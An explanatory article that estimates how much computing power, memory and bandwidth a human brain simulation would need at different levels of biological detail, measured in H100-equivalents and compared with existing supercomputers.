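# Is the Human Brain Expensive to Simulate? Its Computing Needs Against Training Runs, Data Centres and Hardware to 2050

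## What it means to simulate a brain, and what "expensive" is measured against

A brain simulation is a computer program that models how nerve cells in all or part of a brain change state and signal to one another over time. Neuroscientists use such programs to test ideas about circuits that they cannot record in full. The computing power needed to simulate an entire human brain depends on how much biological detail the program keeps, so there is no single answer to whether it would be expensive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) quotes estimates of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying brains into software. On paper, about fifteen NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, could supply the low figure, and the high figure would take about fifteen million billion.

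Whether a simulation is expensive also depends on the budget of whoever is funding it. Renting a thousand such chips for a year would strain the budgets of most university laboratories but would be a minor expense for a company that trains large AI models.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and when it passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a fibre to other neurons. The spike reaches them through junctions called synapses, where it usually releases a chemical that shifts the receiving cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes those strengths. A program that simulates a brain therefore has to track both the neurons and the synapses, which outnumber the neurons by more than a thousand to one.

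The usual neuron count, 86 billion, comes from a small sample. As *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* recounts, Azevedo and colleagues found an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They used the isotropic fractionator, which turns tissue into a uniform suspension so that a few samples can represent the whole. For half a century before that, researchers had believed the number was about 100 billion, according to von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) in *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data do not justify 86 billion either, and gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. Neuron counts also vary between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that all found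 differences of 100% or more between individuals. The dispute over the average matters little for estimates of computing needs, because Goriely's whole range moves the total by less than a third in either direction.

Synapses add more to the computing requirement, and nobody has counted them across a whole human brain. The summary website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists the human total as "TBD". The report itself gives 100 to 1,000 trillion for the brain and 164 trillion ± 17% for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the human cortex at about 100 trillion spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. A working range of 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^14 synapses includes both cortical figures. If anything, it is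 low for the whole brain, since it allows almost nothing for the regions outside the cortex.

Much of the spread arises because researchers calculate the total number of synapses by multiplying uncertain figures. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex and multiplies by volume, so each additional 100 cubic centimetres of cortex adds 66 trillion synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse belongs to two cells. If the per-neuron figure counts only incoming synapses, halving makes the total too low by a factor of two. The average number of synapses per neuron is also hard to determine. A single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, whereas 10^14 synapses shared among the cortex's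 16 billion neurons come to about 6,000 each.

### Three aims under one name

People who talk about simulating a brain may have any of three projects in mind, and the projects carry different bills.

The least demanding kind of brain simulation is a model about the size of a human brain. The programmer chooses numbers of neurons and synapses close to those in a real brain, connects them at random or by statistical rules, and checks whether the computer can run the model. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a basic human-scale model that researchers ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, chips also used to train AI systems). Such a run tests hardware and software. It requires no knowledge of any particular person's brain, and its success is not evidence that the model thinks.

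Emulation requires much more than this. The model has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves as the brain does for the same reasons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' website, an emulation must at least cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types, and work at the timescale of spikes. No such map exists for the human brain. The largest piece imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, so we currently lack the data for a human emulation, however powerful the computer.

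A third aim is to match what a brain can do, however the brain does it. Large language models such as ChatGPT are the obvious example. Schons credits them with surpassing people in many cognitive tasks, and their inner workings have little in common with brain tissue. An estimate for this aim, called a task-matching estimate, can leave out any biological detail that does not affect performance. A successful emulation would do whatever the brain does, so the computing it needs is an upper limit on the minimum needed to match the brain's abilities. But a program that does a person's job with little computing would not show how much is needed to copy that person's brain.

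A broad definition of "simulation" is more useful for questions of cost. It covers every running brain model and treats an emulation as a demanding kind of simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a model that matches outputs without reproducing the mechanism behind them. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up.

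### Operations, rates and slowdown

Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the rate in operations per second.

Suppose that one model neuron takes 10 FLOP to update and that the program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, a typical step. One second of brain time then requires 100,000 FLOP, so a machine must perform 100,000 FLOP/s to keep pace with the brain. A minute of brain time requires 6 million FLOP on any machine, and a machine that performs only 10,000 FLOP/s takes ten minutes to simulate it. Slowdown is the number of seconds of machine time per second of brain time, so this simulation has a slowdown of 10, while one that runs in real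 time has a slowdown of 1. The human-scale run on 14,000 GPUs had a slowdown of 120, which means it took two minutes to simulate each second.

Confusing totals with rates can produce very large errors. The forum post *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same* gives about 10^23 "FLOPS" for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 10^30 for training it in one second. But 10^23 is the total for the whole training run, so doing it in one second would require 10^23 FLOP/s. The post's second figure is too high by a factor of ten million, which is roughly the number of seconds in a few months of training, and the total already includes that time.

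A FLOP also has a precision, the number of bits in each number. Shorter numbers take less memory and the chip handles them faster, but they are rounded more coarsely. This rounding can cause serious errors in brain models, because the program adds very small changes to comparatively large values. For example, a membrane voltage of −67 millivolts that should drift back to a resting value of −65, closing 1% of the gap in each step, first changes by 0.02 millivolts. In the standard 16-bit format the values available near 67 are 0.0625 apart, so the result rounds back to −67 every time and the voltage never moves. With 32 bits the spacing is below a hundred-thousandth of a millivolt, and the problem disappears. Programmers can often make 16 bits work by storing the distance from rest instead of the voltage itself, but they have to check each variable. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations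 when they estimate arithmetic and 32-bit numbers when they estimate memory, a reasonable compromise that somewhat understates the hardware needed.

### One H100 as the measuring rod

The H100, a data-centre chip introduced by NVIDIA (2022), is a convenient unit for all this. Newer chips outclass it (the Blackwell Ultra, for instance, has 288 GB of memory), but analysts still express large collections of AI hardware in H100-equivalents. Besides its arithmetic rate, a chip has a memory capacity, the amount of data it can hold close to its arithmetic units, and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between that memory and those units. NVIDIA publishes the basic figures for the SXM, the most powerful version of the H100; dividing these figures gives the right-hand column.

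| Property | One H100 | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 20 billion 32-bit numbers, less than one for every four neurons in a brain |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds to read the full memory once, as long as 240 steps of 0.1 ms |
| General arithmetic, 32-bit | 67 TFLOP/s (6.7 × 10^13) | 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s (9.89 × 10^14) | about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte |

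NVIDIA's specification gives the matrix rate as 1,979 TFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, on the chips in its cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as large without it. Sparsity here means a fixed pattern in which two of every four numbers are zero, and a brain's wiring does not fit that pattern. The matrix rate that applies to a brain simulation is therefore 989 TFLOP/s, roughly fifteen times the general rate.

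A spiking network can hardly use the matrix units' fifteenfold advantage. These units multiply solid blocks of numbers, which is most of the work in a language model. To use them for a brain, a programmer would write the synapses as a grid, with a column for each sending neuron, a row for each receiving one, and a zero wherever two neurons have no connection. With 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, at most one cell in about 74 million would be nonzero. Neighbouring neurons connect far more densely than distant ones, so a programmer would cut the grid into local blocks, but these would still be mostly zeros. A commenter on another forum post, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, estimates that the local wiring of the cortex has ten or more empty places for each real synapse. At ten to one, the hardware would have to process 10^15 entries a hundred times a second, or 10^17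 FLOP/s, mostly multiplying by zero. That ratio is an estimate rather than a measurement, but even a tenfold waste would cut 989 useful TFLOP/s to 99, barely above what the general units offer.

Low firing rates make matrix multiplication even less efficient for a spiking simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus. At one spike a second and 10,000 steps a second, only about one neuron in 10,000 fires in each step, and the matrix columns for the others contribute nothing. The rest of the program updates each neuron's voltage, compares it with the threshold and resets it after a spike, none of which uses a matrix. So 67 TFLOP/s is the fair figure for a spiking simulation, and 989 TFLOP/s is fair for a task-matching program built like a language model. A model that replaces spikes with smooth average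 firing rates and wires its regions densely would fall somewhere between.

The choice of arithmetic precision can decide whether a machine looks big enough. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster, at its original size of 100,000 H100s, at more than 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In general 32-bit arithmetic, the same chips peak at 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The researchers warn that software, memory bandwidth and the links between chips keep real simulations below these peaks.

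### Four budgets

One way to measure the computing a simulation needs is to count its total operations, as AI developers do for training runs. Simulating an hour of brain activity takes the same number of operations whether the simulation runs fast or slowly. An H100 running at full speed on general arithmetic performs about 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP in a day.

Machine capacity is the number of chips that a simulation occupies at once. The simulation needs enough chips for its arithmetic, memory and bandwidth, so whichever of the three needs the most chips sets the number. Running the simulation 10 times slower cuts the arithmetic and bandwidth requirements to a tenth, but the memory requirement stays the same because the machine still has to hold the whole model.

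Chip rental prices give a rough way to convert computing into money. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud vendor's page, lists an H100 at $2.65 an hour on demand in 2026. At that rate, one chip running continuously costs about $23,000 a year, and a thousand cost about $64,000 a day. Prices vary by vendor, and companies that own their hardware have different costs.

For electrical power, the standard is the brain itself. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the brain's power at 15 to 25 watts. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, as much as 28 to 47 brains, not counting cooling or the rest of the server.

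## How many operations a second each level of biological detail needs

The computing that a real-time simulation needs depends on how many parts the model has, how much arithmetic it takes to update each part once, and how often the program does so. For a clock-driven simulation, which updates every neuron and every synapse at every time step, the formula is:

FLOP/s = steps per second × (neurons × FLOP per neuron update + synapses × FLOP per synapse update)

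The usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds means 10,000 steps a second, and halving the step doubles the total number of operations. The numbers of neurons and synapses come from anatomy, while the number of operations in each update depends on the equations the modeller chooses.

### Two worked examples

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs about the least computation of any model that produces spikes. It treats the membrane as a leaky store of charge, and when the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of brain time. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also computes how the sodium and potassium channels in the membrane open and close, so its equations produce the spike without an artificial reset. This takes four or more variables and from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP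 per millisecond. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into segments and repeats this work for each one.

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios. The simple one combines integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses, in which each arriving spike sets off a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The detailed one gives each neuron five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and uses Tsodyks-Markram synapses. These synapses have limited resources that run down when spikes come in quick succession and then refill, so later spikes in a burst can have less effect than the first.

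In the detailed scenario a neuron costs 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s and a synapse 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s, which is 345 operations and 8 operations per step. For the whole brain:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. About 210,000 H100s could supply that much general 32-bit arithmetic if every chip ran at its peak.

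Simplifying the neurons therefore saves very little computation. With integrate-and-fire neurons, the neuron term falls to at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but an alpha-function synapse still takes about four operations a step (three multiplications and an addition, by a direct count), or 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s for all the synapses together. The simple scenario needs half as many operations a second as the detailed one, even though its neuron term is at least 80 times smaller.

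Leaving out synapses can make an estimate much too low. For the mouse, with about 70 million neurons, the website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), while a figure caption in the full report gives about 0.1 PFLOP/s. At the detailed rate, 70 million neurons alone need 0.24 PFLOP/s, so the caption most likely covers only neurons.

A programmer can avoid most of the synapse calculations if the synapses are simple enough. When all the excitatory synapses on a point neuron share the same curve, the program can add their currents into one running total and do work for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Event-driven simulation extends this saving to more complicated synapses. At one spike a second and two operations per arrival, the whole brain then needs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Ordinary modelling choices can therefore change the estimate by more than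 a factor of 1,000, even when there is no disagreement about the biology.

### The ladder of 2008

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 onward, each level keeps what the previous one tracks and adds more. The report gives no figure for operations a second at the two most abstract levels, which represent the brain as information-processing modules or connected regions, or at the last, a quantum simulation.

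| Level | What the model tracks | Parts × FLOP × steps per second | FLOP/s in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and changing synapses | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 |
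| 6. Metabolome | A hundred small molecules, including neurotransmitters, in each compartment | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | A thousand proteins and small molecules, and the activity of genes | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Ten states for each protein, such as how it joins with others | 10^20 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell these complexes sit | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 |
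| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 |

The often-quoted range of 10^15 to 10^30 runs from level 3 to level 9. Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts "quite debatable", and two of the rows need correcting. The figures for level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. At level 5 they specify 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment but count that amount at every 0.1-millisecond step, so their result is ten times too high and should be 10^21. An appendix to the roadmap has a larger error in the opposite direction. It gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^15 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments because it uses 1,200 FLOP per second where it should use 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. The corrected estimate is 1.2 × 10^21, which agrees with the corrected figure for level 5.

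Shorter time steps account for much of the growth in demand at the most detailed levels. Moving from level 9 to level 10 raises the demand by thirteen orders of magnitude, nine of which come from shortening the step from a microsecond to a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Physicists simulate ion channels atom by atom, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that these runs cover a few microseconds at most, even on high-performance machines, while a channel often takes milliseconds to open. They see no realistic prospect of simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. The runs can, however, supply numbers for the coarser models.

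The detailed scenario, at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, falls between levels 4 and 5. It uses the same kind of equations as level 5 but has five compartments per neuron, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom have about 10,000, one for each synapse. A common rule of thumb gives far fewer than 10,000. It sets the length of a compartment at a tenth to a twentieth of the distance over which a voltage fades to about a third of its initial value along the fibre, which allows compartments of up to 100 or 200 micrometres. Where a neuron branches heavily, the stretches between branches are short, so compartments must be about 10 micrometres long.

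Interpolating between the two sets of figures gives about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s across the brain for each additional compartment per neuron. At about 230 compartments each, the neurons would need as much computing as the synapses do in the detailed scenario. At 10,000 compartments they would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the corrected figure for level 5. Going from five compartments to a few hundred would therefore only double the total, and it would be enough to give a dendrite (one of the branches on which a neuron receives its input) many separate segments.

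### One neuron as a deep network

Some neuroscientists think that even a single cortical neuron's behaviour is too complex for any simple model. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) fed synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output spikes to the nearest millisecond. A good match required a network with five to eight layers.

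Most of that depth was needed because of NMDA receptors. With these removed from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. An NMDA receptor is a channel at the synapse that opens fully only if the membrane around it is already excited. Active synapses that sit close together on a dendrite therefore amplify each other, and the neuron's response depends on where its inputs land as well as how many there are. A point neuron cannot reproduce this because it does not represent the location of its inputs.

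The computing estimate depends heavily on the size of the network used to model each neuron. Each million parameters takes about two million operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. At one million parameters per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twelve times the detailed scenario, and the original network had several million parameters. But Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The ELM Neuron*, matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 parameters by using units with slowly fading memories instead of a generic deep network. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, the total falls to about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Both totals are too high because they treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, while most of the brain's neurons are granule cells of the cerebellum, which are small and have only a few short dendrites.

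The depth of the network in the 2021 experiment is good evidence that dendrites compute, but a poor guide to how many operations they need, because a different network did the same job with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Both networks imitated a model of a rat cell, so neither result covers anything that model left out, such as learning.

There is also a case for using simpler neuron models. In Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, his own two-variable model covers 21 features of neuronal firing with 13 FLOP per millisecond, whereas the Hodgkin-Huxley model covers 19 with 1,200. But his variables do not correspond to anything physical in the cell, so a modeller cannot use them to work out, for example, the effect of changing one type of channel. The Izhikevich model's advantage also shrinks when accuracy matters, because small time steps raise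 its computing needs to hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond, by the later counts that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. In a clock-driven simulation, the choice of neuron model hardly affects the total computation, since neurons account for such a small part of it.

### Which details a faithful emulation needs

Simulating a brain at any level above the lowest relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small, fast processes influence large, slow ones only through a few summary quantities. Software that emulates an old computer relies on this too, since it copies the machine's bits and ignores the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water has no such separation, because small eddies alter large ones. If brains were like turbulence in this respect, a model that left out the smallest scale could never be an emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that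 whole-brain emulation would then be infeasible.

Noise is one reason to expect a cut-off well above the level of molecules. Ion channels open and close partly at random, yet people still think coherently. An error smaller than this noise should therefore be hard to tell from the brain's own variation. One objection is that noise tends to average out, while a wrong equation causes an error in the same direction every time. Even a small change can matter if it is consistent. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair the formation of memories by altering how one family of receptors responds. The behaviour of those receptors is therefore important, but a modeller might capture the drug's effect by changing a number in a synapse equation, without simulating individual molecules.

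There is also evidence against using a model with too little biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. A population model averages over groups of neurons, so it cannot simulate the stimulation of a single neuron.

The disagreement about dendrites is mostly over how many compartments to model. Following Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, Zanichelli and colleagues take two to five to be enough in many situations, but they also say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Given the operation counts above, using the higher number would roughly double or triple the computing needed.

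Long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synaptic strength that researchers think underlies memory, matters more for what the emulation can do. Both scenarios leave it out, so neither emulation could form new memories. That might be enough for what Sandberg and Bostrom call a "functional" emulation, which has to produce only basic kinds of brain activity such as slow-wave sleep. But it rules out a "species generic" emulation, which by definition has a full human capacity to learn.

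Adding plasticity can require little extra computation. In the standard rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. If the program uses 100 operations for this each time a spike reaches a synapse, and each neuron fires once a second, the brain needs an extra 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 0.1% of the detailed scenario. But this rule doesn't capture how plasticity depends on bursts and firing frequency. More advanced rules track the calcium that flows into each synapse. If that takes eight more operations per synapse per step, it would double the synapse term. Nobody yet knows which rule holds over days in a living brain, because the changes involve chains of molecular reactions that are hard to observe for that long.

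Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond instead of simply exciting or inhibiting them. There are also hundreds of neuropeptides, which act similarly and can linger because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. The evidence that they matter is strong. Zanichelli and colleagues point to many behavioural defects in mutant worms that lack particular peptides, and to the role of peptides in feeding, aggression and sleep in fruit flies.

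How much these chemicals add to the computation depends on how finely the modeller has to track them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a grid of cubes 10 micrometres wide for chemicals that spread outside cells. A human brain would contain 1.4 × 10^12 such cubes (they print 10^18, an arithmetical slip). If only the average concentrations in each cube matter, following a hundred chemicals per cube, at ten operations per chemical and a thousand updates a second, takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a tenth of the detailed scenario. Level 6 of the ladder also follows a hundred chemicals, but in each of 10^16 compartments, with a thousand operations per chemical and ten times as many updates a second. It needs about seven million times as much computation. Fiala argued for something like level 6 because chemical messengers inside the cell and adaptation by its proteins contribute to the computation, and those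 processes do take place in spaces far smaller than a 10-micrometre cube.

There is less evidence on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They influence nearby neurons to some extent, but neither scenario includes them. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each one took as many operations to simulate as a five-compartment neuron, they would add 2% to the total.

Adding all of this to the detailed scenario (230 compartments per neuron, calcium in every synapse, a grid of neuromodulators, and glia) gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, three times the original figure. The requirement rises towards 10^25 FLOP/s only if the relevant chemistry differs from one tiny compartment to the next and changes within a fraction of a millisecond. Local chemistry is therefore the open question that could raise the estimate most, by a wide margin.

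Expert opinion is of limited help. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which span seven orders of magnitude in the roadmap's table. Two participants thought that a more abstract model might be enough. Two others expected that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, although most of the work could move to levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. The poll is nearly twenty years old and covered a small group that included philosophers and an economist.

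### Testing the question in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the necessary level of detail as an empirical question and propose to answer it in the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record brain activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules in the same individual animals, then build models with and without a given detail and see which predict the animal's activity and behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a similar test, in which researchers would build one model at the highest possible resolution and simplify it step by step until the results visibly change.

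The computing needed for these animals is within reach even at levels that are hopeless for a human brain. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues lists about 6,200 synapses for the worm and 50 million for the fly. The roadmap's table implies 10^10 FLOP/s per human synapse at level 6. If the computing needed scales with the number of synapses, as the roadmap predicts for compartment models, a level-6 worm needs about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly less than the peak of one H100. A level-6 fly needs 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak of about 7,500 H100s.

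The worm is a good animal for testing the role of neuropeptides. Deleting a peptide from a model that includes them should give the simulated worm the same defect as a mutant lacking that peptide, a test that can't be run on a model without peptides. For fruit flies, models of the whole brain have predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, built one such model from integrate-and-fire neurons. Its success is evidence that levels of detail that need fewer operations can be enough, at least for short, stereotyped behaviours that involve no learning.

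Other available tests are too coarse to settle parts of the dispute. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on larval zebrafish, a model has to predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. The recordings have one sample a second, which might be enough to reveal the effects of a slow neuromodulator. But a test of dendrites requires checking whether the model gets individual spikes right, and the sampling is too slow for that. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with single-spike precision.

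A good match between a model and recorded brain activity can also mislead, because very different parameter settings may produce the same activity. A simple model with enough parameters may fit a recording for the wrong reasons, and a detailed model has even more parameters to adjust. Researchers can reduce this risk by intervening in the brain, for instance by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off, and checking whether the model responds to the same intervention as the animal does.

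Results from small animals may not carry over to people. Most neurons in *C. elegans* signal with graded voltages rather than spikes, and even if point neurons suffice for a fly, they may not suffice for human pyramidal cells with their NMDA receptors. Settling that question requires studying mammalian cortex. The largest densely reconstructed piece from a mouse is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. At the roadmap's level-5 rate, simulating it would take roughly 80 H100s, which many universities could rent. The wiring data is less ready than the hardware, because people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons.

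## Memory and data movement

The operation counts so far leave out the time it takes to move numbers from memory to the arithmetic units. In a brain simulation, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In the detailed scenario (five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses), each synapse takes 8 operations per step and about 16 bytes of memory, or half an operation per byte. An H100 can do 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 97% of the time.

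A 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, found that memory bandwidth and the latency of links between processors were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment models.

### Holding the synapses

In the detailed scenario, each synapse needs at least four numbers: the address of the compartment that receives its signal, its strength, the resources it has left, and the share of those resources that the next spike will use. Its current need not be stored separately, because it can be added directly to a running total for the receiving compartment. Four 32-bit numbers take 16 bytes, so 1.7 × 10^14 synapses take 2.7 petabytes (1 PB is 10^15 bytes). That would fill the memory of 34,000 H100s with 80 GB each.

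One existing machine, the US supercomputer El Capitan, could hold the model in memory almost twice over. It has more than 5.4 PB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But its arithmetic rate of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s is only an eighth of what the clock-driven version needs.

The neurons take up very little memory unless the modeller divides each one into many compartments. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has four variables, so a neuron with five compartments needs 80 bytes. The whole brain's neurons would then need 6.9 terabytes, which 86 H100s could hold. With 230 compartments per neuron, they would fill about 4,000 H100s, and with 10,000 they would fill 172,000, five times as many as the synapses need.

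Sixteen bytes per connection is tight, because they must also hold its delay, but existing software comes close. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, describe a version of the simulation program NEST that stores every synapse individually across many GPUs. In their main test, each 64 GB GPU held 2.53 billion synapses, which leaves at most 25 bytes per synapse. They also ran the network at 1.5 times that density, which leaves about 17 bytes. They found that connections determined the peak memory use of very large models, while neuron parameters and recorded spikes added little.

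A simulator also needs an index to find the right synapses when a spike arrives from another chip. The obvious index, with a 4-byte entry for every neuron in the brain, would take 344 GB on every chip, more than four times an H100's memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by listing only the neurons that have targets on the local processor. In a test that covered 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut total memory use by 35%.

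Storing each value except the address in 16 bits reduces each synapse to 10 bytes and the machine to about 21,000 H100s. Further savings are possible because the two short-term variables depend only on when the sending neuron fired. If all of that neuron's synapses onto one type of target have the same parameters, they share the same values, and the program can store those values once for the whole group. Each synapse then needs only its own address and strength.

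A machine of 10,000 H100s would have 4.7 bytes of memory per synapse. That is enough for an address and a coarse strength, but not for any variables that change separately at each synapse. The alternative is to delete synapses. Many are weak and a few are strong, so a programmer might remove the weakest half or more and hope that the network behaves the same. This is risky for an emulation, since thousands of weak inputs together can move a neuron's voltage as much as a few strong ones.

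### Reading every synapse at every step

A clock-driven program reads all 2.7 PB at every step, 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Running in real time therefore means reading 27 exabytes a second (1 EB is 10^18 bytes). This takes 8.1 million H100 chips at their rated bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, or about 9 million if each one sustains 3 TB/s. The arithmetic needs only about 210,000 chips. Writing the two short-term variables back after each update raises the bandwidth requirement by half, to about 12 million chips at the rated bandwidth.

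This result is easy to check. Reading an H100's full memory once takes as long as 240 steps, so the 34,000 H100s needed to hold the model are 240 times too slow to read it at every step. Multiplying 34,000 by 240 gives about 8.1 million H100s. The model could still run on 34,000, but with a slowdown of at least 240. If arithmetic were the only limit, the slowdown would be about 6.

Programmers can reduce the traffic by computing several time steps each time they load data from memory. Spikes take time to travel, so if every connection has a delay of at least 1 millisecond, one neuron cannot affect another for ten steps, and the program can load a synapse, compute all ten steps and then write it back. This cuts the traffic to a tenth, but handling it would still take 810,000 H100s, almost four times as many as the arithmetic requires.

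### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of this reading is unnecessary, because at one spike a second, a typical synapse receives a spike in only one step out of 10,000. In the other steps, its variables only decay towards their resting values, following an exact formula.

Take the synapse's resources, written as a fraction x of the full amount. Between spikes they refill exponentially, with a time constant τ:

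x after a gap of length Δ = 1 − (1 − x before) × e^(−Δ/τ)

Suppose a spike leaves a synapse with half its resources, τ is 500 milliseconds, and the next spike comes a second later. The formula gives resources of 1 − 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 93%, when that spike arrives. A clock-driven program would reach this value in 10,000 steps, with a small error in each. An event-driven program doesn't update the synapse until the spike arrives, then computes one exponential. It does the same for the other short-term variable, applies the jump the spike causes, and adds the result to the receiving compartment's current.

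Each event takes two or three exponentials, at about 20 operations each, plus the jump, the delivery and some bookkeeping, for a total of 70 to 100 operations. At 100 operations per event and one spike a second, the brain's synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1/800 of what the clock-driven version needs.

The total falls by a factor of 44, much less than 800, to about 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron has no such shortcut, because its channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, which in turn depends on the channels. The program still has to update the neurons at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 95% of the total. A range of 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s leaves room for higher firing rates, some plasticity and the overhead of managing events. At peak speed, 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could supply it.

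That result depends heavily on the neurons having only five compartments. Raising the number to 230 only doubled the clock-driven total, but it increases the event-driven total from 3 × 10^17 to about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is roughly the clock-driven model's original total. The dispute over how much detail dendrites need hardly affected the earlier estimates, but it is now one of the main questions about the size of the machine.

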